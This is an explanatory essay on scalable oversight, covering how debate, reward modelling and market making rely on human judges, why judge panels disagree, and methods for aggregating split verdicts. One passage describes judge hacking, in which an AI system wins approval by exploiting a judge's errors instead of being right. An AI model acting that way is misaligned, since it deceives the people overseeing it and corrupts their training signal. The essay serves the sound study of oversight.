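# What oversight protocols should do when human judges disagree

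## How oversight protocols use human verdicts and why judges split

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Developers train today's AI models partly on human judgement. People choose the better of a model's outputs, and training makes similar outputs more likely. This works only as far as people can tell good outputs from bad. Someone who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run, or from reading medical advice whether it is sound, ends up rewarding what looks right. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the idea behind most proposed remedies, which is to reduce a hard problem to easier ones that people can still judge reliably.

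Several procedures, or protocols, try to do this. They differ in how AI systems help, but each ends with a person, the judge, giving a verdict that rewards, accepts or rejects the AI's output. Most of the founding proposals describe a single judge, but real projects employ many, and they often disagree about the same output. Several judges who give verdicts on the same question form a panel, and when they do not all agree, the result is a split verdict.

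Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he takes tablets for high blood pressure and has had a headache since yesterday, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen. The chatbot answers that a normal dose for a few days is fine. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with some blood-pressure drugs, can harm the kidneys, but many otherwise healthy adults take it for a few days without trouble. A layperson would struggle to judge whether the advice is safe, and two competent doctors might disagree.

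### From verdict to reward

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. One system might argue that the ibuprofen advice is safe and the other that it is not, taking turns to make short statements. The second might point out that the man never said which tablets he takes, and the first might reply that a few days at a low dose rarely matter. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, training pushes both systems towards whatever persuades the judge. Irving and colleagues conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case honesty is what persuades. Since human time is expensive, they also suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most debates by itself, so the human verdicts it learns from would affect many other debates.

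Developers train a reward model on human verdicts, then use it to score an AI's outputs during training. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed repeating this step in levels, a method called recursive reward modelling. At the lowest level, judges might rate something they can check, such as an AI's lists of known drug interactions. Developers train a reward model on these ratings and use its scores to train an assistant that lists interactions well. At the next level, judges rate whole pieces of advice, including the ibuprofen answer, with the assistant's list beside them. Developers use these verdicts to train a second reward model, and use that to train a more capable system, which can help people judge something harder. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from level to level. They consider only one AI and one user,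 and leave the question of how to combine different users' preferences outside their scope.

Market making replaces the contest between debaters with a forecast. Evan Hubinger proposed it in a 2020 post, *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts the probability that the judge will assign to an answer at the end of the procedure, and a second model looks for the argument that will change this prediction most. The predictor might start at 70% for "safe", drop to 40% when the arguer brings up the kidneys, and rise to 55% when it brings up the short course and the low dose. They continue until the prediction stops changing. The judge then states a final belief, say 60%, after reading all the arguments. Training rewards the predictor for how close it was to that number at each step, and the arguer for the size of the shifts it caused. After training, developers discard the arguer and keep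 the predictor, which should answer new questions as the judge would after hearing everything relevant.

A jury-style panel replaces the single judge in these protocols with several. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels judge debates. Working alone, each judge chose between two statements, with a confidence from 0 to 100, then read the debate and chose again. The researchers let the group talk or pool its votes only after that. A panel needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns its verdicts into one outcome or one training signal. If three of five doctors call the ibuprofen advice safe, majority rule gives the chatbot the same reward as a unanimous panel would. A rule that sets the reward to the vote share, the fraction of judges who chose an answer, gives 0.6, and one that requires unanimity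 gives nothing.

### How often judges split

How much raters agree depends heavily on what they judge. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, all three human raters agreed on pass or fail for 99.7% of the criteria. Those criteria were factual checks, such as whether a computed value was right or a required field was there.

Agreement falls once graders must weigh quality. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare an AI's work with a human expert's, without telling them which was which. The average comparison took over an hour. The researchers scored each pair of graders who judged the same work 1 if they made the same choice, 0 if they made opposite choices, and 0.5 if only one declared a tie. Agreement averaged 70.8%. Choosing at random between the two pieces of work would give 50%, so the professionals were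 only about two fifths of the way from chance to full agreement.

HealthBench, a large test of AI answers to health questions, is closer to the ibuprofen question. Physicians judged whether an AI's reply met a written criterion, yes or no. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined 29,511 such cases and found that the physicians split on 22.5%. The figure would probably be higher with more graders, since about 94% of the cases had only two. When a panel of three splits on a yes-or-no question, two of its three pairs disagree, so if a third physician had differed from the first two as often as they differed from each other, about a third of the cases would have split.

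Agreement among judges can vary widely even within one subject, as two studies of chatbot replies about mental health show. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user on five aspects of safety. The simulated users' suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. All three clinicians agreed on 74.7% of the 450 ratings and split two to one on 25.1%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies. Their agreement on a related measure, the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most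 about replies on suicide and self-harm.

The two measures are not interchangeable, but the gap looks too wide to come only from how they are calculated. Both groups used a rubric, but the psychiatrists scored eight broad factors, while the clinicians who worked for Bentley and colleagues filled in a form of 30 defined items. Those clinicians also all came from one company, practised beforehand and received feedback between batches. These differences probably explain a good part of the gap. The higher figure measures how consistently the clinicians applied the rubric, not whether the rubric is right about danger.

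Older figures look similar. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2015 study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time overall and 48% of the time on borderline cases. They also cite a 2023 study of chatbot answers in which human raters agreed about 80% of the time.

### Four sources of a split

Some splits come from mistakes. One doctor forgets, or never knew, that ibuprofen interacts with the man's tablets, and the other is right. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell name biases, missing expert knowledge and a limited capacity to think a question through as reasons people answer wrongly. Inconsistency is another kind of mistake. Borgohain and Mariathas point to a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the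 same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the 22.5% comes from such inconsistency.

Judges may also be answering different questions. "Safe" might mean safe for a fit man of forty or for a man of seventy-five with weak kidneys, and the man did not say which he is. The best evidence on such ambiguity again comes from HealthBench, where physicians had separately marked 8,526 of the cases for whether the user's message lacked needed context or was unclear. Graders split on 28.0% of the cases with such gaps, compared with 13.2% of the cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those where the only gap was in medical knowledge. Doctors seem to disagree more when they have to guess about the patient than when the science is unsettled. However, the marks account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

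Instructions can mislead a judge in the same way. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal trial debate on a question in theoretical computer science, in which a lay judge sided with the lying debater because the judge had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next trial, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout.

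Even judges who agree on the question and the facts can hold different values or standards. One doctor calls the ibuprofen advice unsafe because it does not send the man to a pharmacist first, while another thinks a chatbot that sends everyone to a pharmacist is useless. Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists, who described distinct outlooks that prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or attention to the person's culture. They conclude that the ratings diverged on principle, and that averaging them erases the clinical views behind them. Three interviews are thin support for such a general conclusion, and people asked to explain a rating tend to find a principle for it after the fact. The ratings do lend the conclusion some support, because the psychiatrists leaned in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Carelessness alone would not produce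 that pattern, but a habit of marking high or low could.

Protocols that show arguments to the judge add another source of disagreement, because an argument may persuade only some judges. Carro and colleagues tested this with AI judges, instructing some to start from a true belief about a topic and others from a false one. In panels of three copies of the same model, reading the debates widened the gap between the two groups, raising accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges that started from the true belief and lowering it from 10.9% to 3.9% among those that started from the false one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, however, debate improved accuracy in both groups. Where debate does drive judges apart, training that rewards winning will favour systems that find the arguments a particular judge is open to. This can become judge hacking, in which a system wins approval by exploiting a judge's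 errors instead of by being right.

A three-to-two vote looks the same whatever the source of the disagreement, and a single split can have several sources, so identifying them requires evidence beyond the vote count.

### What a protocol can do with a split

The simplest response to a split is to take the majority's verdict. Deliberation lets the judges talk before they give their final verdicts, so that a judge who has noticed something can tell the others. Abstention means giving no verdict on the disputed question, which lowers coverage, the share of questions that get a verdict. Escalation sends the question to more judges or to a higher authority. A protocol can also preserve the split, for instance by training a reward model on the vote share, so that advice three of five doctors accept gets a lower reward than advice all five accept.

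Which of these makes sense depends on why the judges split. Extra votes help against scattered mistakes. They cannot supply missing information, such as the age of the man with the headache, and on a question of values a majority shows only which outlook was more common on the panel.

Researchers saw the issue early but mostly postponed it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that an AI system facing a question on which people disagree could choose an action that is reasonable either way, or do nothing while people deliberate further. It also asks whether teams would judge better than individuals. But Irving and Askell wrote mainly about the values of one person, because they considered that problem hard enough. Carro and colleagues observe that debate experiments before 2026 also relied on a single judge per debate.

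AISI now lists several of these options among its research questions. It asks whether training improves when developers weight ratings by the raters' confidence, pool the ratings of several people, or let people discuss an output before they rate it. AISI asks this about outputs whose quality has a true answer that someone could in principle know, even if nobody knows it yet. That assumption fits disagreements caused by mistakes, and many caused by ambiguity or persuasion, but it fits poorly when two doctors differ over how much caution a stranger with a headache deserves. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper on AISI's site by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, counts plural and contested values as a bottleneck in human supervision, separate from biased judgement.

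## Telling mistakes from real differences of view

If one of the doctors judging the ibuprofen advice forgot a drug interaction, a protocol should find the error and discard that verdict, or at least outvote it. If the doctors differ over how cautious a chatbot should be with a stranger, neither has made an error, and a protocol that discards one verdict implicitly sets a policy. But treating every difference as a legitimate view trains the AI partly on slips and misreadings.

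Research on data labelling has divided along the same line. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes an older tradition that assumes each item has one true label and counts departures from it as errors. A newer one, called learning from disagreement, treats those departures as useful information, and in its simplest form trains a model on everyone's answers instead of the majority's. Its supporters can point to systematic disagreements, such as conservative raters being less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic. More careful labelling is unlikely to remove that difference. Ivey and colleagues object that the newer approach gives too much weight to mistakes and deliberate sabotage. Each side is right about some disagreements, and several methods can help to tell which ones are errors and which are real differences of view.

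### Asking the same judge twice

The simplest test is to ask a judge the same question again some time later. A judge who reverses their verdict either had no settled view or made a mistake on one of the two occasions. The systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that published work on language technology rarely reports how much raters agree with themselves.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use repeated ratings to argue that some recorded preferences reflect no actual preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. They looked for the same pattern in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, and found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave scores of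 10, 50 and 100 to the same routine greeting in reply to "Hello".

Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, answers that people give because the task demands one. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because the reply can seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers had picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't describe ratings in general, and nobody could ask the raters what they had been thinking.

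Rewording a question tests something similar. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request worded differently.

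Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency does not just cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that unstable judgements tend to be lenient. Another possible explanation is that someone who marks nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency might then remove a lenient outlook along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models. They also accept that some unstable answers are worth keeping, since a person who prefers one reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can learn.

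Asking a judge to rate the same answer again won't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time. A doctor who never learned about the drug interaction will call the ibuprofen advice safe in March and again in June. Repeat ratings also won't reveal differences in how judges read a criterion. If one judge always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look perfectly reliable.

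### Asking for reasons

Judges' explanations can reveal errors that their verdicts alone do not. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), raters decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. They then reviewed their own and each other's explanations and rejected those they judged unsound. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after raters checked their own work and to 0.69 after they checked each other's. Part of that rise is automatic, because removing outlying labels leaves the rest in closer agreement. Peers can also reject a sound reason because it is unfamiliar, so the labels that raters themselves withdrew are better evidence of error.

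Judges' reasons can also show that they disagree even when their verdicts match. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compares how often pairs of raters who chose the same label gave the same type of reason with how often pairs who gave the same type of reason chose the same label. It concludes that reasoning is the main source of variation. Two doctors might both reject the ibuprofen advice, one because of the risk to the kidneys and the other because it never mentions a pharmacist. If a new version fixed only one of these problems, their verdicts would differ.

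People can misreport their own reasoning, so it also helps to know what they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of AI answers so that raters had to move a mouse over the words to see them. Three people compared each pair. Raters who re-read an answer tended to agree more with the others, while long reading times went with less agreement, probably because the comparison was hard. Raters were especially likely to skip the later parts of an answer. Judges may therefore disagree about whether an answer is safe simply because one of them did not reach the warning in its last paragraph.

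### When experts apply different standards

The mental health study by Jafari and colleagues makes the most detailed case that some disagreements between judges are differences of principle. The three psychiatrists discussed the rubric and practised with it for 90 minutes before scoring the replies, and did not know which of four AI models had written each one. Their agreement was still poor. With all eight factors pooled, the intraclass correlation was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to 0.525, which is still only fair by the usual standard.

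Agreement was lowest on boundaries, the factor for how clearly a reply set out the AI's limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, including 96% of those that Expert A gave a 4. In a later interview, C said a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. These standards fit their wider outlooks, since A put safety first and C worried about how little an AI knows about a user's circumstances.

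Some of the statistics support this account less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which they describe as structured disagreement worse than chance. But a judge who gives nearly every reply the same mark can hardly be scoring replies in the opposite direction from the others, so the negative figure probably reflects C's strictness more than any such opposition. They also cite C's average scores of about 4.7 and 4.8 on the two harm factors as evidence that C saw more danger than the others did. But they describe every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), which would mean that C saw very little danger.

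The interviews are more convincing, but it is unclear what kind of difference they show. Jafari and colleagues call the split over boundaries a conflict of values. It could also come from a vague criterion that A and C read differently, which Ghafouri and colleagues would treat as a fault in the questionnaire. Researchers could help settle this by asking the psychiatrists separately whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it should. The psychiatrists would almost certainly agree on the first question, and any split on the second would be a real difference of view.

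Discussion can also help tell a mistake from a real difference of view. If one doctor mentions the interaction and the other had forgotten it, the split was a mistake. Borgohain and Mariathas draw on earlier work that separates disagreements experts can resolve by structured discussion from those they cannot. They think most of the HealthBench disagreement they can explain is resolvable, because it is associated with missing context. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that the psychiatrists might have agreed out of conformity, in a field where, as the third psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence of an earlier mistake unless the judges can name the fact or argument that changed their minds.

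### Checking whether a split follows a group

When judges split by profession, school of thought or background across many questions, random mistakes are unlikely to be the cause. Such patterns were faint in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians grading cases in their own specialty were no less likely to disagree, though the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded. About 82% of the variation came from neither the physician nor the criterion, and this remainder mixes physicians' reactions to particular cases with plain inconsistency. The 2.4% figure captures only how strict each physician is overall, so two equally strict physicians could still differ every time the question is whether to send someone to a pharmacist.

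NUTMEG, the statistical method that Ivey and colleagues propose, looks for group patterns and noise at the same time. Its input is a table of which rater gave which label to which item, together with the group each rater belongs to. The method assumes that every item has one true label per group, and that the groups' labels may or may not differ. A rater *j* gives the group's true label with probability θ<sub>j</sub>, the rater's competence. The rest of the time the rater "spams", a term that covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage, and picks a label at random according to personal habits, ξ<sub>j</sub>. If the group's true label is *t*, the probability that rater *j* gives label *a* is

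P(a | t) = θ<sub>j</sub> · [a = t] + (1 − θ<sub>j</sub>) · ξ<sub>j</sub>(a),

where [a = t] is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not. A doctor with a competence of 0.9, who chooses evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" when spamming, gives the group's label 95% of the time.

Nobody can observe the true labels or the competences, so an algorithm looks for the values that best explain the table. It estimates a label for each group on each item and a competence score for each rater. Suppose family doctors and kidney specialists label hundreds of answers, and the specialists keep marking ibuprofen advice unsafe where the family doctors mark it safe. NUTMEG would give those answers two labels, one for each group. If a single family doctor marks one of these answers unsafe, and often disagrees with the other family doctors on other answers, NUTMEG would treat that verdict as noise.

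Ivey and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. They created 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As they increased the share of items on which the groups differed, majority voting and four statistical methods that assume a single truth got more of the minority's labels wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of them and lost little accuracy on the majority's. Its competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, its closest predecessor. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on its views, but at 10% the method would have needed more than 15. NUTMEG also tended to overestimate disagreement between groups that rarely disagreed.

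The simulation was a favourable test because the artificial raters behaved just as NUTMEG assumes. Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used NUTMEG's labels to train models that predict how people of different genders, ages, races and education levels will rate a text. These models predicted a new set of people's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or everyone's raw answers. For offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly, which Ivey and colleagues attribute to disagreement that did not follow these demographic groups.

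NUTMEG's definition of noise matters more for oversight. The method treats scattered disagreement as noise, so a lone family doctor who spots a danger that the others missed looks like a spammer. It treats systematic disagreement as a legitimate group view, even when it comes from a misconception common to all family doctors. It also needs a long record of labels, so it cannot show whether a single three-to-two vote reflects a mistake or a real difference of view.

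### Choosing whose views count

When a difference of view is real, someone still has to decide which view the AI should follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed making that decision openly. Its system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge something new. A developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, half of them women, and the system draws 100 matching juries from the dataset's raters. It averages the predicted scores within each jury and returns the result of the median jury. It also reports how often juries of the same make-up would have decided otherwise.

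Gordon and colleagues built their model with a dataset of 107,620 online comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five raters from a pool of about 17,000. An ordinary model, which makes one prediction per comment, missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.90 points. Adding the raters' group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Group membership accounted for only about a third of the improvement, so methods that give each group a single view, as NUTMEG does, may miss important differences within groups.

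Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The proportion of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, whose raters were 74% White, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries changed 14% of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic, mostly on comments that had already divided the raters. Some of that change may not be due to who sat on the juries, because the study compared their decisions with those of the ordinary model, not with those of the same system running a jury that mirrored the dataset.

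The argument for jury learning is that a developer who trains on majority labels has already chosen a jury, usually without noticing. The choice depends on who happened to sign up for the labelling work. Making the choice explicit lets other people inspect it, dispute it and see which decisions would change with a different jury. The system also improved most where the ordinary model was worst. The average error for Black raters fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

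Critics can answer that this only moves the dispute. People who disagree about whether a comment is toxic will also disagree about who should sit on the jury, and whoever picks the jurors can largely pick the verdict. Gordon and colleagues concede much of this. A developer could exclude a group on purpose, or pick racist jurors by accident and get a racist model. A company could also use the jury to avoid taking a position and to deflect blame. They propose that companies publish their juries and let outsiders challenge the make-up, much as lawyers in American courts can object to the removal of a juror. That would make the choice easier to contest, but somebody would still have to rule on the challenge. The 14% figure suggests that the choice of jury has consequences, but it doesn't show which jury is right.

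Jury learning is also poorly suited to questions of fact. If the judges disagree about ibuprofen because some of them forgot a drug interaction, the developer needs jurors who know about it, and a jury that mirrors the population could easily have none.

### When the minority is right

On a question of fact, a minority may know something that most judges do not. The usual remedy is to give more weight to judges who are confident or have been accurate before. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that needs no record of past accuracy. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one given more often than people predicted.

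Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people in their study wrongly said yes, and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew the capital is Harrisburg said no, but expected to be outnumbered, since they could guess why others would get it wrong. "No" therefore got more votes than predicted. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because both sides were about equally sure.

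Suppose the man with the headache names his tablets, and a panel of doctors must say whether they are safe with ibuprofen. If they are, 90% of doctors will say so. If they are not, 60% will still call them safe, because many have never heard of the interaction. The doctors know these percentages, but start out thinking that either case is equally likely, and each treats their own opinion as evidence. A doctor who thinks the tablets are safe then puts the chance that they are at 60%, and predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of colleagues will say "safe". A doctor who thinks they are unsafe puts that chance at 20%, and predicts that 66% of colleagues will say "safe".

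If the tablets are dangerous, 60% of a large panel will vote "safe", and the average prediction for the "safe" vote will be 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. "Safe" wins the vote but gets a smaller share than predicted, while "unsafe" gets 40% where the doctors expected 27%, so the rule correctly selects "unsafe". If the tablets are safe, 90% vote "safe" against a prediction of about 77%, and the rule selects "safe", the majority answer.

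Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose, and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The art results show why majorities can fail even when everyone on the panel is informed. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted that shared knowledge once for each person. The rule reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a vote close to even, which gave the rule little information to use.

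Oversight panels are usually much smaller than the groups in these studies. With five doctors and the same percentages, the rule would catch dangerous tablets 66% of the time, while a majority vote would catch them 32% of the time. The rule would also call safe tablets dangerous 8% of the time, compared with 1% for the majority vote. That trade-off may be acceptable for drug safety but not for questions where false alarms do a lot of harm.

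The rule also depends on what judges know and how honest they are. If all the available evidence is misleading, the rule will pick the answer that best fits that evidence. A judge who wants "unsafe" to win can claim to expect that hardly anyone will choose it, so Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme that rewards accurate predictions and honest answers.

The guarantee proved by Prelec and colleagues assumes that there is a correct answer and that people's votes are evidence about it. When doctors disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be, cautious doctors may just be more common than their colleagues think. "Unsafe" would then be surprisingly popular, and the rule would choose it for that reason alone.

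## Majority and weighted voting

Carro and colleagues compared majority rule with discussion in 2026. The main argument for majority rule dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members. His result applies only to questions with a correct answer, and it relies on strong assumptions about the judges that oversight panels often fail to meet.

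### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every judge has the same probability *p* > 1/2 of choosing correctly, and that the judges' verdicts are independent, so learning that one judge is right does not change the chance that another is. The theorem then shows that the majority of an odd-numbered panel becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows, with a probability that approaches 1.

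Suppose each doctor who judges the ibuprofen advice is right 70% of the time. In a panel of three, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five doctors the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven, 92.2%.

The theorem also implies that adding judges makes a majority less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time. If each doctor is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because most have never heard of a particular drug interaction, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask one doctor.

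This case matters for oversight because protocols such as debate exist for questions that people judge badly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI safety research itself includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their historical examples is the aether, an invisible medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted despite a lack of evidence. Polling more of those physicists would not have corrected the mistake. Voting only amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong, so a protocol's arguments or AI assistance must raise their accuracy above one half before voting can help.

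### What the margin shows

The theorem gives the chance, before anyone votes, that a panel will be right. A developer who has just seen a three-to-two vote needs to know the chance that the winning answer is correct. A judge who is right 70% of the time is 7/3 times as likely to vote for an answer if it is correct as if it is wrong. Each vote for an answer therefore multiplies the odds that it is correct by 7/3, and each vote against it divides them by the same factor. Opposing votes cancel, so a three-to-two vote supports the winner no more than a single judge's verdict does.

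List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, gives the general formula. If an answer had probability *q* before the vote and won by a margin of *m* votes, the probability that it is correct is

q · p<sup>m</sup> / (q · p<sup>m</sup> + (1 − q) · (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>).

With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, it gives these results:

| Vote for "unsafe" | Vote share | Chance that "unsafe" is correct, from a prior of 50% | The same, from a prior of 10% |
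|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 98.6% | 88.5% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 92.7% | 58.5% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 70.0% | 20.6% |

The last column could describe a chatbot whose medical advice is usually safe. If judges vote three to two against one of its answers, that answer is probably still safe, but majority rule would reject it.

The formula does not include the size of the panel or the vote share. Starting from even odds, a two-thirds majority of three judges makes the winning answer 70% likely to be correct, while a two-thirds majority of thirty makes it more than 99.9% likely. List concludes that an institution that requires more than a simple majority in order to avoid mistakes should set a fixed margin, not a fixed proportion. Judges of this accuracy need a margin of four to reach 95% from even odds, so a developer might keep adding judges until one answer leads by four votes.

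List points out that, under the formula, a vote of 507 to 493 supports the winner more than a vote of 12 to 0 does, because the margin is 14 instead of 12. But if a thousand independent judges were each right 70% of the time, about 700 of them would agree, and a vote as close as 507 to 493 would practically never happen. Anyone who sees a vote that close should doubt the formula's assumptions before trusting the verdict.

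The formula also requires judges to be equally accurate whichever answer is true, and List shows that without this the size of the panel matters again. The doctors in the earlier drug-interaction example don't meet this requirement, since 90% of them recognise safe tablets but only 40% recognise dangerous ones. A "safe" vote is weak evidence because it is only 1.5 times as likely when the tablets are safe as when they are dangerous. An "unsafe" vote is stronger evidence because it is four times as likely when they are dangerous. Starting from even odds, one doctor's "safe" verdict makes it 60% likely that the tablets are safe, but a three-to-two vote for "safe", which has the same one-vote margin, makes it only 17% likely.

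### When judges make the same mistakes

Independence often fails even when judges never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several causes of error that judges can share, including evidence, concepts and methods, and conditions such as a hot or noisy room. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in court, and many expert panels, form their views from a single body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors will not help. Judges of a debate likewise all read the same arguments, so one clever but false argument can fool most of them.

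A standard approximation for the cost of these correlated errors comes from survey sampling. Score each judge 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If σ² is the variance of one judge's score, the average score of *n* independent judges has a variance of σ²/n. If the scores of each pair of judges have a correlation of *r*, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. That is the variance that a smaller number of independent judges would have, namely

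n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Seven judges whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.3 provide as much information as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.3) = 2.5 independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise this effective size above 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

The effective size does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where something misleads them. Their average accuracy is 70%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.19. The majority of a very large panel would get the misleading questions wrong almost every time, so it would be right on about 80% of all questions. Now suppose the doctors are right about 97% of the time on 36% of questions and 55% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy, correlation and effective size are the same as before, but the majority of a very large panel would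 get nearly every question right. The majority's accuracy depends on whether there are questions that most judges get wrong, which an average correlation does not measure.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created an example in which the correlation was misleading. They took ten AI judges' votes on which of two answers was better and reversed the answer key on some pairs where judges with a known bias had already backed the other answer. This imitates a blind spot that only part of the panel has. Reversing 20% of the key lowered the measured correlation from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised the effective size from 3.4 to 6.0 judges, so the panel looked more independent by the usual measure. But the verdicts that at least three quarters of the judges supported became less accurate.

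### Shared errors in panels of AI judges

The most detailed measurements come from panels of AI judges, which can produce thousands of verdicts cheaply. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority label from 100 human raters. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

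All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Ambiguous questions explain only part of these shared errors. On questions where at least 80% of the human raters agreed, the panel's effective size was still only 2.7.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human raters would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. That implies an average correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, well below the 0.33 to 0.39 that Kohli found among the models on the same datasets. But the comparison favours people because the human majority supplied the answer key. A mistake that most people made would count as correct, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong. Kohli also treated the raters as interchangeable, which hides mistakes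 that particular groups of raters share. People probably make more varied mistakes than these models, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

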